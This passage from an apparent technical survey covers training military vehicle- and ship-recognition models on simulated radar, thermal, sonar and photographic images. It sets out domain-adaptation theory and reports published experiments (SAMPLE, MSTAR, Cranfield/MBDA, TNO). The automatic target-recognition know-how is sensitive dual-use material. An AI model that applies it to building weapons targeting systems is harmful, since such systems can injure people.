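
Without its correction for small samples, the bound is:

error on real images ≤ error on simulated images + ½ · divergence + λ

- The error on simulated images is the share that the model gets wrong among new images from the same simulator.
- The divergence measures how differently models can behave on the two sets of images. Take any two models of the kind the developer is training, and count how often they give different answers, once on simulated images and once on real ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of models shows.
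- λ (lambda) is the joint error. Of all the models the developer could train, one has the lowest total when its error rates on simulated and real images are added together. λ is that total.

Suppose a tank classifier gets 2% of simulated images wrong and half the divergence is 15%. The best joint model gets 1% of simulated images and 2% of real ones wrong, so λ is 3%. The ceiling is then 2% + 15% + 3% = 20%. The proof takes three steps, which the same numbers illustrate:

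1. Whenever the classifier and the joint model disagree, one of them is wrong. They can therefore disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of simulated images.
2. Their disagreement can grow by at most 15 percentage points between simulated and real images, so they disagree on at most 18% of real images.
3. The classifier can be wrong on a real image only if it disagrees with the joint model or if the joint model is wrong too. That gives at most 18% + 2% = 20%.

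The true error could lie anywhere below that ceiling.

The error on simulated images is easy to measure. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David's group trains a second classifier to tell unlabelled simulated and real images apart. If it does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero. If it separates them perfectly, half the estimated divergence reaches its maximum of 100%. The estimate tends to be too low, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. Large neural networks can usually find some trace of the renderer, so for current models the ceiling on real-image error may often be close to 100%, which makes it uninformative.

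λ is the term that nobody can measure without labelled real images, because it includes the joint model's error on them. As Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough labelled images for that would have no need to borrow a model from another domain. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews, which a program had to classify as positive or negative, and there they assumed that λ was small enough to ignore. The assumption was reasonable, since words of praise mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchenware. A developer with simulated images of an enemy vehicle has to assume the same thing with less to support it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the available data look identical whether the transfer succeeds completely or fails completely.

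The correction for small samples loosens the bound further. For a simple review classifier (complexity 1,601 on the theory's scale) and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product category, the correction is roughly 970%, although the error itself cannot exceed 100%. The group acknowledges that it had far too little data for a meaningful figure. The estimated divergence was still informative, because models lost more accuracy in moving between product categories that were easier to tell apart. Developers can use the bound to decide what to work on, but not to certify a finished model.

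### Why low simulated error says little

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how a model can score almost perfectly in its training domain and still fail elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

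At least three rules fit the training images: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also correctly classify test images with the same layout, so only a test set that differs systematically from the training set can distinguish between them.

This problem is severe with simulated images because the test images usually come from the same program and 3D models as the training images. If a developer has one mesh per vehicle type, a network can learn a quirk of the T-72 mesh, such as an oddly placed facet, and use it to identify every simulated T-72. Rendering another million images of that mesh would not help. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large real datasets contain shortcuts, some of them fine patterns almost invisible to people.

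The shortcut raises the divergence term in the bound. A model that uses the mesh quirk and one that uses the vehicle's shape agree on every simulated image. If they disagree on 40% of real images, half the divergence is at least 40%, however low the error on simulated images is.

Peng, Usman and colleagues (2018) measured a very large loss of this kind in *Syn2Real* but did not trace it to particular cues. They rendered 152,397 images of 12 kinds of everyday object, such as buses, horses and knives, from 1,907 3D models. A network trained on these images classified 99.9% of held-out renders correctly but only 28.1% of real photographs. The same network trained on real photographs reached about 87%. The network was already old in 2018 and the classes were civilian, so the size of the loss is no guide to current military models.

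### Three kinds of shift

The bound combines all differences between simulated and real images into a few totals, but these differences have separate causes, and reducing one can make another worse.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In appearance (covariate shift) | The images, while the correct label for any given image stays the same | The model trained on vehicles on grass and now sees them in snow |
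| In class frequency (label shift) | How common each type is, while each type looks the same | The training set has as many tanks as trucks, and the road has 30 trucks for every tank |
| In what a class looks like (conditional shift) | The link between image features and types | Only T-72s carried fuel drums in the simulation, but real T-62s carry them too |

Shifts in appearance are the most favourable case for theory, because some rule is correct in both domains and the difficulty is finding it from the training images. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that one line of theory on new domains assumes that only this kind of shift occurs.

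A developer can correct for a shift in class frequency with arithmetic if the new frequencies are known. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks gives an image a 60% chance of showing a tank, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. On a road with 30 trucks per tank, the odds fall to 1.5 to 30, a chance of about 5%. An army rarely knows the mix of vehicles it will meet, and it may have few examples of the rarer types in its training data. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the theory to combined shifts in appearance and frequency, and describes how imbalance makes models less confident and less accurate on rare classes.

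Shifts in what a class looks like can do the most damage. In the fuel drum example, hull shape and wheel spacing still separate the two tanks, so a good joint model exists and λ is small. However, training on the simulation does not push a network to use those features rather than the drums. If the image is so coarse that the drums are the only visible difference, no model can do well in both domains and λ is large. The extreme case is a label such as "hostile" instead of "T-72". If both sides use T-72s, the correct label for the same image depends on the place, and better images cannot solve the problem.

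### Fidelity and domain randomization

Higher fidelity should shrink the divergence. If simulated images matched real ones exactly, any two models would disagree equally often on both sets. The images don't have to be perfect, because only differences that the model can pick up add to the divergence. Fidelity also affects λ. If a 3D model has the wrong turret, its images won't look like the real vehicle even with perfectly simulated sensor noise. The main limitation is that a developer can match only known conditions, so a force that doesn't know where it will fight can't simulate the place accurately.

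Domain randomization addresses that limitation by widening the range of training images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, argued that with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". They tested this on a robotics task, locating simple solid shapes on a table. In every simulated image they gave the objects, table and floor random plain colours, gradients or checks. They also moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. They kept the size and shape of the objects realistic.

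Colour therefore never helped predict the answer, and the network had to use shape and size. The detectors were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. However, the simulator was crude, and the group had used no real images of the task in training.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the reasoning. An image depends on relevant properties x, such as the object's pose, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over all values of e. If the label does not depend on e, this pushes the network towards predictions that do not depend on it either.

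The developer therefore has to correctly separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones. Randomizing a relevant property removes useful information. For example, a network trained on Liiv and colleagues' thermal images, in which drone brightness is random, cannot learn that motors run hot.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, give a bound for a deployment domain that nobody has seen, when the developer has several training domains. The ceiling on the error is the sum of four terms:

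- the average error on the training domains, weighted to resemble the deployment domain as closely as possible
- the distance between the deployment domain and the closest mixture of training domains
- the largest divergence between any two training domains
- any difference in the labelling rule

Greater variety in the simulated images makes it more likely that some mixture of the training domains comes close to the deployment domain. But it can also increase the divergence between training domains, and the network may make more errors on them because it has more to learn.

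Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer simulates vehicles on grass and on snow, the average error is 4%, and the divergence between the two landscapes is 10%. The ceiling on the error is then 14% for a patrol that meets some vehicles on grass and others on snow. The ceiling is higher for vehicles on patchy, half-melted snow. A mixture in this theory contains some whole images from each landscape, so images of vehicles on patchy snow don't fit any mixture of the two, and their distance to the nearest mixture raises the ceiling above 14%.

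*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states that domain randomization assumes real conditions have some chance of appearing in the randomized simulation. It adds that developers do not know in advance which settings will work best, and usually adjust them after seeing how the model performs in the real world. This requires real test data, which may not exist for an enemy vehicle.

Research on robot control suggests further limits. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that an earlier guarantee for uniform randomization weakens roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the number makes the bound more than eight times worse. It recommends using existing real data to focus on plausible simulations. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the trained controller breaks a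 safety limit in the real environment. This happens partly because the controller's own actions can lead it into situations where the simulator underestimates the danger. A recognition model's outputs don't affect what it sees in the same way, so this result applies to it only partly.

### Feature alignment

Feature alignment changes the network instead of the images, and it requires labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones. One part of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a second part uses the features to name the object. A third part predicts from the features whether the image was simulated or real. Training adjusts the first part so that its features help the second part name the object but don't help the third identify the source. If this succeeds, the two sets of images have similar features, and both the simulated error and the divergence,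 now measured on the features, are low.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that this is not enough. In their example, here with vehicles added for illustration, each image has a single feature:

| Vehicle | Simulated, before | Real, before | Simulated, after alignment | Real, after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
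| Tank | −0.5 to 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Truck | −1 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

Before alignment, the rule "tank if the feature is between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for every image in both sets. Alignment adds 1 to the simulated values and subtracts 1 from the real ones, which gives both sets the same even spread from 0 to 1. However, simulated tanks now have the same values as real trucks, so a model that classifies every simulated image correctly gets every real one wrong. Any change to the rule that lowers the error rate on simulated images raises it by the same amount on real ones, because the two rates always add up to 100%.

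The bound still holds because alignment has raised λ from zero to 100%. The developer sees perfect accuracy on simulated images and perfect alignment, but has no labelled real images that would reveal the mistake.

Differences in class frequency cause errors even without such a mix-up. Suppose half the simulated images show tanks but only 10% of the real ones do. After perfect alignment, the features have the same distribution in both sets, so the model must label the same share of each set as tanks. If it labels every simulated image correctly, it also labels half the real images as tanks, so it mislabels at least 40% of the real images. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method of this kind, the combined error on the two domains cannot fall below a minimum, which rises as the class frequencies move apart. They also trained digit recognisers on one collection of digits and aligned them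 to another. Accuracy on the new digits rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, although accuracy on the training digits kept improving.

Alignment can also make transfer fail where it would otherwise have worked. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a problem in which a model trained only on the first domain works in the second, but one trained with alignment does worse than random guessing.

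In practice the results are mixed. When Peng and colleagues aligned features in their 12-class test, accuracy on real photographs rose from 28.1% to 51.6%. In detection, one alignment method cut its own measure of the difference between the simulated and real images from about 50,000 to 0.4, but the detector's mAP on real photographs was 0.04, compared with 0.06 without alignment. They suggest that the detector was too poor on real images at the start for alignment to help. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite another explanation, that objects fill only a small part of a scene, so aligning whole images mostly aligns the backgrounds. This could be a particular problem for drone and satellite images, in which a vehicle may cover a few dozen pixels.

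### Adding labelled real images

Theory also gives a rule for combining simulated images with labelled real ones. A small real set is noisy. A simulated set can be as large as the developer likes, but its bias does not shrink with size. Ben-David's group worked out the weighting of the two sets that gives the lowest upper bound on the error. Above a certain number of real images, the best weight for simulated images is zero, however many simulated images there are.

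That number is the model's complexity divided by the square of the gap between the domains, where the gap combines half the divergence, its sampling correction and λ. With a complexity of 1,601 and a gap of 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled real examples. Halving the gap would quadruple it to about 12,500. These values are for a simple text classifier and do not show how many tank photographs a neural network needs. They suggest that simulated images stay useful up to a larger number of real images when the simulator is better and the model more complex.

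### Conditions nobody simulated

None of this guarantees good performance in conditions that the developer failed to anticipate. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that no method can generalise to every possible unknown domain, because for any fixed model someone can construct a set of images on which it performs badly. Developers therefore have to assume something about where the model will be used. In Albuquerque and colleagues' bound, the assumption concerns the distance between the deployment domain and the closest mixture of training domains. Nobody can calculate that distance for a place or sensor that has not yet produced any images. Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly conclude that adding variation to the training set doesn't ensure that it covers the conditions of use, because some of them are unpredictable.

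These theorems assume that the deployment domain is fixed, but in war an opponent can change it by adding nets, cages or decoys, and has an incentive to choose the changes that make the model fail.

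## Experiments that train on simulated images alone

Developers cannot work out from theory how accurate a model trained on simulated images will be on real ones, so researchers measure it. In the strictest experiments, they train a model without any real images of the target objects and then test it on real sensor data. This matches the situation of a military force that has a 3D model of an enemy vehicle but no labelled real images of it.

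Experiments that train on simulated images alone can still draw on real data. Many developers start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which has learned to respond to edges, corners and textures, and then train it further on simulated images. Some place the simulated vehicles on real backgrounds, and some build the simulation from records of the same vehicles that appear in the test. Others compare several training methods on the real test images and report the best one, which a military force without real images could not do. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these aids its developers used.

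### Radar with closely matched simulations

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which Lewis and colleagues published in 2019, pairs each real radar image with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. It has 806 pairs for training, at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 for testing, at 17 degrees. Five of its ten vehicle types are Soviet and also appear in MSTAR: the 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23-4. The other five are American, including the M1 and M60 tanks. In the strict version of the test, a researcher trains a model only on the simulated images and tests it on the real ones.

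Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, list several ways in which SAMPLE makes recognizing real vehicles after training on simulated images easier than it would be in real use. The images cover only viewing angles from 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle, out of 360. That leaves out views from straight ahead, from behind and from the side, which may be the hardest. SAMPLE's makers also used 3D models of the actual vehicles in the real images and corrected them using notes and photographs taken during the collection. Finally, they shifted each real image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in its simulated partner. This couldn't be done in the field, because choosing the right partner image requires already knowing the vehicle's type.

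Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained a range of networks on SAMPLE's simulated images. A ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, classified 63.8% of the real images correctly after ordinary training. They then tried methods that keep a network from fitting its training images too exactly:

- Gaussian noise adds fresh random grain to every training image, so exact pixel values stop being a reliable cue.
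- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each step, so that no decision rests on a single feature.
- Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one, for example 91% T-72 and 1% for each of the nine other types.
- Mixup blends two images, say 70% of one and 30% of another, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- Cosine loss rewards the network for an output that points towards the right answer, and gives nothing extra for a larger, more confident output.
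- Adversarial training works out which small pixel changes would most increase the network's error, makes those changes, and trains on the altered image.
- Bagging trains several networks separately and averages their answers.

The best single network combined noise, dropout and label smoothing and reached 91.1%. Adding bagging brought several combinations to almost 95%. The simulated images were the same throughout, so changes in the training method alone removed about three quarters of the plain network's errors. These results were the first strong evidence that a model could learn to recognise real vehicles from simulated radar images, but it was unclear how much they depended on the close match between SAMPLE's simulated and real images.

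### Radar with 3D models from the internet

Camus and colleagues simulated the ten MSTAR vehicle types with MOCEM and tested on all 3,203 real MSTAR test images, which show the vehicles from every side. They based the simulation on how much a force would know about each part of the scene. A force would know its own radar, so they simulated the sensor accurately. It would know the vehicles roughly, so they used one 3D model per type from the internet. It would not know the surroundings, so they did not try to reproduce them.

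The 3D models were wrong in many small ways. The bulldozer's blade is raised in the simulation but rests on the ground in the real images, and the model is 30 centimetres too long, about one resolution cell. The ZIL-131 truck is 40 centimetres too long and lacks its rear bumper and front winch. The T-62 has the wrong turret shape. The T-72's turret points in a different direction and its fuel drum is missing. The simulator treated a wooden log strapped to the back of the ZSU-23-4 as metal.

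Camus's group then applied the methods of Inkawhich and colleagues to these images, training 50 networks for each combination. The training method that had reached 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%. Always answering "BMP-2" would have scored 18%, because 587 of the 3,203 test images show that vehicle. The score was low partly because the real vehicles no longer sat exactly where the simulated ones did. Shifting the simulated vehicles by up to five pixels in each direction during training raised scores, but the best was only 54%.

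Poor simulation could have been the cause, so the group ran a second test on SAMPLE's own simulated images. It left the real test images unshifted and added real images of other T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. The 3D models still matched the test vehicles for three quarters of the training images. The best score fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% when the training images were randomly shifted. Later papers cite this 66% for the earlier methods, though the test is still easier than a full MSTAR test.

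The table gives average accuracies for single ResNet18 networks. The last two columns include the random shifts.

| Training method | SAMPLE, original test | SAMPLE, harder test | Internet 3D models, full MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| Label smoothing | 77.5% | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Mixup | 80.1% | 47.9% | 36.0% |
| Cosine loss | 75.7% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
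| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 54.8% | 31.4% |
| Noise, dropout and mixup | 90.3% | 47.9% | 28.6% |
| Noise, dropout and cosine loss | 89.1% | 53.9% | 27.7% |
| Noise, dropout and adversarial training | 89.5% | 66.1% | 36.9% |

The ranking of the methods changes with the test. Adding noise and dropout to ordinary training raised the score by 24 points on SAMPLE but lowered it by 13 when the 3D models came from the internet. Perhaps they help when real images differ from simulated ones mainly in grain but can't correct for a turret of the wrong shape, though that doesn't explain why they lowered the score. Adversarial training alone helped in all three tests, by 9 to 13 points. A developer who chose a method by its SAMPLE score would have picked one of the worst for the more realistic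 case.

The group also reports that every network trained smoothly on the simulated images, including those that scored 20%, so the training record showed no sign of the failure.

### Recovering the loss

Their own method, the first version of the ADASCA training software, combines adversarial training with random changes to the sensor, the ground and the vehicle's position. It varies the resolution between about 20 and 35 centimetres and the brightness of the ground by a factor of about 30 in power. It also randomly sets half of the vehicle's brightest points to zero. The group had to run MOCEM only once, which took two ordinary computers two weeks. One gaming graphics card then produced more than 300,000 varied images a minute.

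ADASCA also uses a simpler adversarial method than Inkawhich and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging pixel changes in 50 small steps. It takes one large step, which is theoretically inferior but worked better and ran much faster in the ADASCA experiments.

Trained on the same MOCEM images as before, the full method averaged 75.3% on the MSTAR test. This settled the question about simulation quality, since the images clearly held enough information to recognise most vehicles. The group also removed the parts of the method one by one. Read from the bottom up, the table of results shows what each part added:

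| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of the parts below, plus averaging over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |
| All of the parts below, plus averaging of ten networks | 74.2% |
| All of the parts below, plus a larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.4% |
| All of the parts below, plus adversarial training | 66.7% |
| All of the parts below, plus randomized radar and ground settings | 50.5% |
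| ResNet18 with random shifts | 25.5% to 43.1% |
| ResNet18 alone | 19.3% to 23.5% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on how bright the developer assumes the ground to be. The higher figures come from a brightness close to that of the real MSTAR ground, and the lower ones from a value that is too dark. A force that doesn't know the ground could choose either value. Randomizing the settings scored 7 points higher than the close guess and 25 points higher than the dark one. This supports the theoretical case for wide variation here, at least for properties unrelated to the type of vehicle.

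The model recognised 96% of the 2S1 howitzers but only 59% of the BTR-60s and 48% of the BRDM-2 scout cars. The known faults in the 3D models don't predict these results well, so inspecting the 3D models by eye would probably not have shown which vehicles would be recognised poorly. The bulldozer reached 82% despite its raised blade and wrong dimensions, and the group's list of faults doesn't mention the BRDM-2.

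Training on simulated images compares better with training on real images when the real images show a different individual vehicle from the one being tested. Camus's group trained an older type of network on real MSTAR images that included only one of the three T-72s. It recognised 93% of test images of that tank but 72% of images of the other two. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80% and 68%. The model trained on simulated images scored 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2, across all three vehicles of each type.

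The comparison is not quite even, because only the simulation-trained model had a larger network, adversarial training and averaging. The group also asks for more experiments, since the test covers only two types. Still, the result is stronger evidence against the usual benchmark than for simulated training. Part of the apparent gap between real and simulated training on MSTAR exists because the real training images show the same individual vehicles, on the same spot, as the test images.

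More simulated views also helped. In a test restricted to five types and SAMPLE's range of angles, the method reached 64% with 386 training images, the number SAMPLE has for those types, and 79% with 2,215 images from the same range. SAMPLE's small size may explain some of the weakness of models trained on it.

### Radar results since 2022

The French group's scores have risen by more than ten points since then, still with 3D models from the internet and on the full MSTAR test. In 2025, combining the ray-tracing simulator Salsa with MOCEM gave about 88%. In 2026, Camus and colleagues reached 86% using Salsa with one kind of ground and 87% with many kinds. Earlier, Delhommé and colleagues reached almost 71% with MOCEM images by varying the individual reflecting points of each vehicle. In an early test, Ødegaard and colleagues (2016) reached 65% by training a standard network directly on simulated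 radar images of ships.

At 87% accuracy, a model trained only on simulated images misclassifies about 416 of the 3,203 test images, compared with about 32 for a 99% accurate model trained on real images. The accuracy lost by training on simulated images is probably smaller than that difference, because the 99% depends on repeated vehicles and backgrounds.

There are two reasons for caution about the upward trend. First, all these models were tested on the same 3,203 images, which the group has now used for years. Choices such as the single adversarial step were based on scores on real images, because the training record gives no sign of failure. A force without real images would have to copy these choices and hope that they suit other vehicles. Second, every score comes from MSTAR's one radar, whose properties the simulators copy. The random resolution might help a model cope with a slightly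 different radar, but these tests do not check that, and they do not include the vehicles in woodland, snow or a town.

Detectors must also distinguish vehicles from the background. In their 2024 experiments, Camus and colleagues trained two pretrained networks on simulated vehicles pasted into real MSTAR scenes, to find vehicles without identifying their type. They tested the networks on real vehicles cut from MSTAR images and pasted into 20 scenes not used in training. RetinaNet reached an average precision of 91.4%, and Faster R-CNN reached 89.3%.

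Both figures use a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25. At the usual 0.5, RetinaNet scores 83.2% and Faster R-CNN 49.2%. The group argues that the usual threshold is too strict for small objects, and the argument has some merit. If a detector draws a 20-by-20-pixel box five pixels too far right and five too low, that box and the correct one share 225 of the 575 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.39. The detection would fail at the usual threshold, although an operator could still easily find the vehicle.

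The detectors did better on real vehicles than on simulated ones, even though they had trained on the simulated kind (91.4% against 88.1% for RetinaNet at the lenient threshold). Camus's group takes this as proof that the training carries over to real data, but the test may favour the detectors. A separate network, also trained on MOCEM images, cut out the real vehicles and supplied the boxes counted as correct. It may have left out parts of vehicles that look unlike the simulation. A test on real vehicles in a real scene, labelled by people, would remove this doubt.

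### Thermal images

The best-documented thermal experiment is in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), by Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues at Cranfield University in Britain and the missile maker MBDA. They wanted a detector for the heat-seeking heads of anti-ship missiles. They built 3D models of nine classes of warship and one ferry, and gave each ship nine sets of random surface temperatures, within limits taken from real images of ships. Funnels, for example, were about 40 degrees hotter than the rest of the ship.

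A missile simulator then rendered each version from 360 directions, at three camera angles and ten distances from 1 to 10 kilometres, which made 972,000 images. Because the simulated sea was flat and the sky plain, a program pasted in clouds, waves, coastlines, oil rigs and icebergs from ordinary photographs, converted to greyscale, during training. The "synthetic only" training set therefore included a good deal of real scenery, though none of it was thermal.

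The real test data consisted of one thermal video of one navy frigate sailing near a coast, with a buoy and a built-up shoreline in view. The group scored only whether the detector found the ship, ignoring the ship's type and class. It used the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high.

| Training images | Best F-score on the real video |
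|---|---|
| Simulated thermal images | 0.42 |
| Simulated images and 8,343 web photographs of the ships | 0.50 |
| The same, with the photographs altered to resemble thermal images | 0.96 |

On the simulated training images, precision was above 0.98 and recall above 0.92 in all three cases, so the simulated scores again did not predict the outcome. The paper's headline figures of 99% precision and 93% recall come from the last row. That model used no real thermal images, but it used thousands of real photographs of the ships it was meant to recognise, found by searching the web for their names. Such photographs would not be available for a new or secret ship.

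The improvement from 0.50 to 0.96 depended on turning the photographs into what the group calls pseudo-infrared images, by changing the brightness of each picture at random. Unaltered, the photographs helped little. A warm funnel is bright in a thermal image but may be black in a photograph, so a network that learns to rely on brightness in photographs can be misled by thermal images. Randomizing the brightness removes that cue and leaves the shape, which both kinds of image share. Westlake and colleagues suggest that the photographs supplied features that their simulated ships lacked.

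The test is weak. Successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so the score describes one ship on one occasion. Each reported score is also the best that the model reached during training, measured on that same video, and without the video nobody would have known when to stop. It seems safe to conclude that the simulated images were not enough by themselves, since even the best score was only 0.42.

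Moate and colleagues (2018) at the British defence company QinetiQ made an earlier attempt with ground vehicles. For *Vehicle Detection in Infrared Imagery Using Neural Networks with Synthetic Training Data*, they rendered vehicles from all sides and used the images to adapt a network already trained on other pictures, an approach known as transfer learning. The network assigns a class to every pixel, and the training needed no hand-drawn labels. The abstract describes recognition in real, high-resolution thermal images as robust but gives no figures.

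The US Army's aviation and missile research centre and Lockheed Martin have also had a joint agreement since early 2020 to find out how useful simulated thermal images are for training, according to *Generating synthetic IR imagery* (2023). The paper's title limits the aim to performance on "similar real IR data", a sensible restriction given the ship experiment.

### Visible-light images

The gap between simulated and real images can be very wide even for ordinary cameras, as Peng and colleagues found with everyday objects. Ordinary cameras should be the easiest case for pretraining, because the pretraining photographs come from the same kind of sensor.

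Kiefer and colleagues compared training a detector for drone images on real images, on synthetic images, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. They describe the result of training on synthetic images alone as "minimal working solutions". Such a detector finds some objects in real drone footage, so a project could start with it while collecting real images. But the researchers mainly advise engineers to use synthetic images as a first stage of training. The objects were also not military, and telling similar armoured vehicles apart is harder than telling a car from a person.

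### Sonar images

Sonar researchers have the same shortage for a different reason. Ships that can tow or carry the sensor are expensive, and someone has to place the test objects on the seabed and record their positions. *Utility of modeling and simulation in data starved scenarios* examines simulated sonar images as training data and reports that they are too clean unless the developer adds the noise, interference, distortion and position errors that a sensor at sea produces. A network trained on clean images can come to depend on detail that a real sonar blurs. The researchers therefore built several such imperfections into their simulated echoes before forming the images, much as the radar work used random noise and resolution.

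In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams removed as many real-world uncertainties as they could. They used AirSAS, a laboratory synthetic aperture sonar that works in air, which let them tightly control the sensor's motion and the position of every object. They then calibrated the real and simulated echoes to a common reference so that they could place an object from one on the background of the other. Each set has 32 scenes.

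The design is the sonar equivalent of SAMPLE's for radar, and it has the same limitation, because no force at sea knows its sensor's path and the objects on the seabed so exactly. Its advantage is that developers can use it to find why a classifier fails. If the classifier fails on a real object against a simulated background but succeeds when the object is simulated too, the fault lies in the model of the object. An ordinary transfer test measures only the total loss in performance, so the developer has to guess whether the model of the vehicle, the ground or the sensor caused it.

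## Experiments that combine simulated and real images

Most developers have at least some real images of a target. Press photographs of parades and manufacturers' brochures are common sources, and a military may hold a handful of its own pictures of a foreign vehicle, but these are far too few to train a detector. Several groups have measured how much it helps to add a few real images to a large simulated set, and how many real images it takes before the simulated ones stop helping.

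### A few photographs per vehicle type

The clearest measurements come from *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker et al., 2024), a TNO study of detectors trained to find and identify 15 types of military vehicle in photographs. Several of the types look alike, including the Leopard, M1 Abrams and T-90 tanks, three tracked howitzers and four wheeled personnel carriers. The researchers rendered 800 images of each type in Blender, 12,000 in total, using 3D models from the Dutch defence ministry. They also collected 959 real photographs from the web and used 24 per type for training, 10 per type for validation during development, and 449 in total for the final test.

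The same researchers had earlier trained a detector on simulated images alone to tell four very different vehicles apart, and it reached an mAP of 0.76 on real photographs. With 15 vehicle types, training on simulated images alone gave an mAP of only 0.338, which they consider too low for meaningful use. They suspect that the 3D models do not reproduce the small differences between similar vehicles.

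Developers can combine simulated and real images in two ways. In sequential training, the network learns first from the simulated images and then from the real ones, a step called fine-tuning. The network may adapt too closely to the simulated images in the first stage, which makes it a poor starting point for the second. In mixed training, each batch (the small group of images that the program processes before it adjusts the network) contains both simulated and real images. Heslinga's group chose mixed training because it worked best in preliminary experiments.

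Half of the training images in the mixed runs were real, so the group had to repeat its few photographs. When it used two photographs per type, each appeared 400 times for every pass through the 800 simulated images of that type. The group randomly changed the contrast, colour, crop and scale so that the copies differed. The two detectors were Mask R-CNN, pretrained on everyday photographs, and Grounding DINO, a foundation model pretrained on a far larger collection of images and text. The scores below use a strict form of mAP, which also measures how closely the boxes fit.

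| Real photographs per type | Mask R-CNN, real only | Mask R-CNN, real and simulated | Grounding DINO, real only | Grounding DINO, real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.338 | – | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.559 | 0.237 | 0.529 |
| 8 | 0.554 | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.802 |
| 24 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.901 |

Adding two photographs per type, 30 in all, to the simulated training images raised the score of Mask R-CNN from 0.338 to 0.559. The photographs alone gave 0.272. The simulated images helped less as the number of photographs grew. They added 0.287 to the score with two photographs per type, 0.137 with eight, and only 0.040 with 24, where the score rose from 0.722 to 0.762, the best Mask R-CNN result.

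The table also shows roughly how many photographs the simulated images can replace. Mask R-CNN scored about the same with two photographs per type and the simulated set (0.559) as with eight photographs per type and no simulation (0.554). Starting from two photographs per type, adding 12,000 simulated images therefore helped about as much as adding 90 photographs. The simulated images helped Grounding DINO less, since it scored well below the eight-photograph result when trained on two photographs per type plus simulation. A developer who can find and label another 90 photographs on the web should probably do that before building a simulator. The comparison matters only for vehicles whose photographs are hard to get, which are the ones developers want to simulate.

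Changing the detector made more difference than adding simulated images once there were 24 photographs per type. Grounding DINO without simulation scored 0.856, and Mask R-CNN with simulation scored 0.762. With two photographs per type, Grounding DINO did no better than Mask R-CNN. Heslinga and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO needs more data because it has many parameters, or that Mask R-CNN gained from its extra labels, which trace each vehicle's outline. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) compares ready-made detectors for military use and concludes that fine-tuning foundation models on images from the intended conditions is still worthwhile, especially for aerial views and small objects.

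A detector with an mAP of 0.559 can still do very poorly on individual vehicle types. With two photographs per type and no simulation, Mask R-CNN identified 3% of the Leopard tanks and 8% of the Patria personnel carriers correctly. Adding the simulated images raised these figures to only 26% and 37%. The group ran each two-photograph experiment three times with different pictures, and the detector was biased towards or against different types each time, so a force with only two pictures of a vehicle can't know whether they are a good pair to train on.

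The variety of the simulated images affected whether they still helped as more real photographs were added. The group made a second simulated set of the same size with much less variety: four background scenes instead of 100, four horizontal viewing angles instead of a full circle, and a single texture. With two photographs per type, Mask R-CNN scored 0.406 using this set and 0.559 using the varied one. With 24 photographs, the less varied set added nothing to its score (0.721 against 0.722), while the varied set still added 0.040. Grounding DINO gained a little from the less varied set at 24 photographs, from 0.856 to 0.884.

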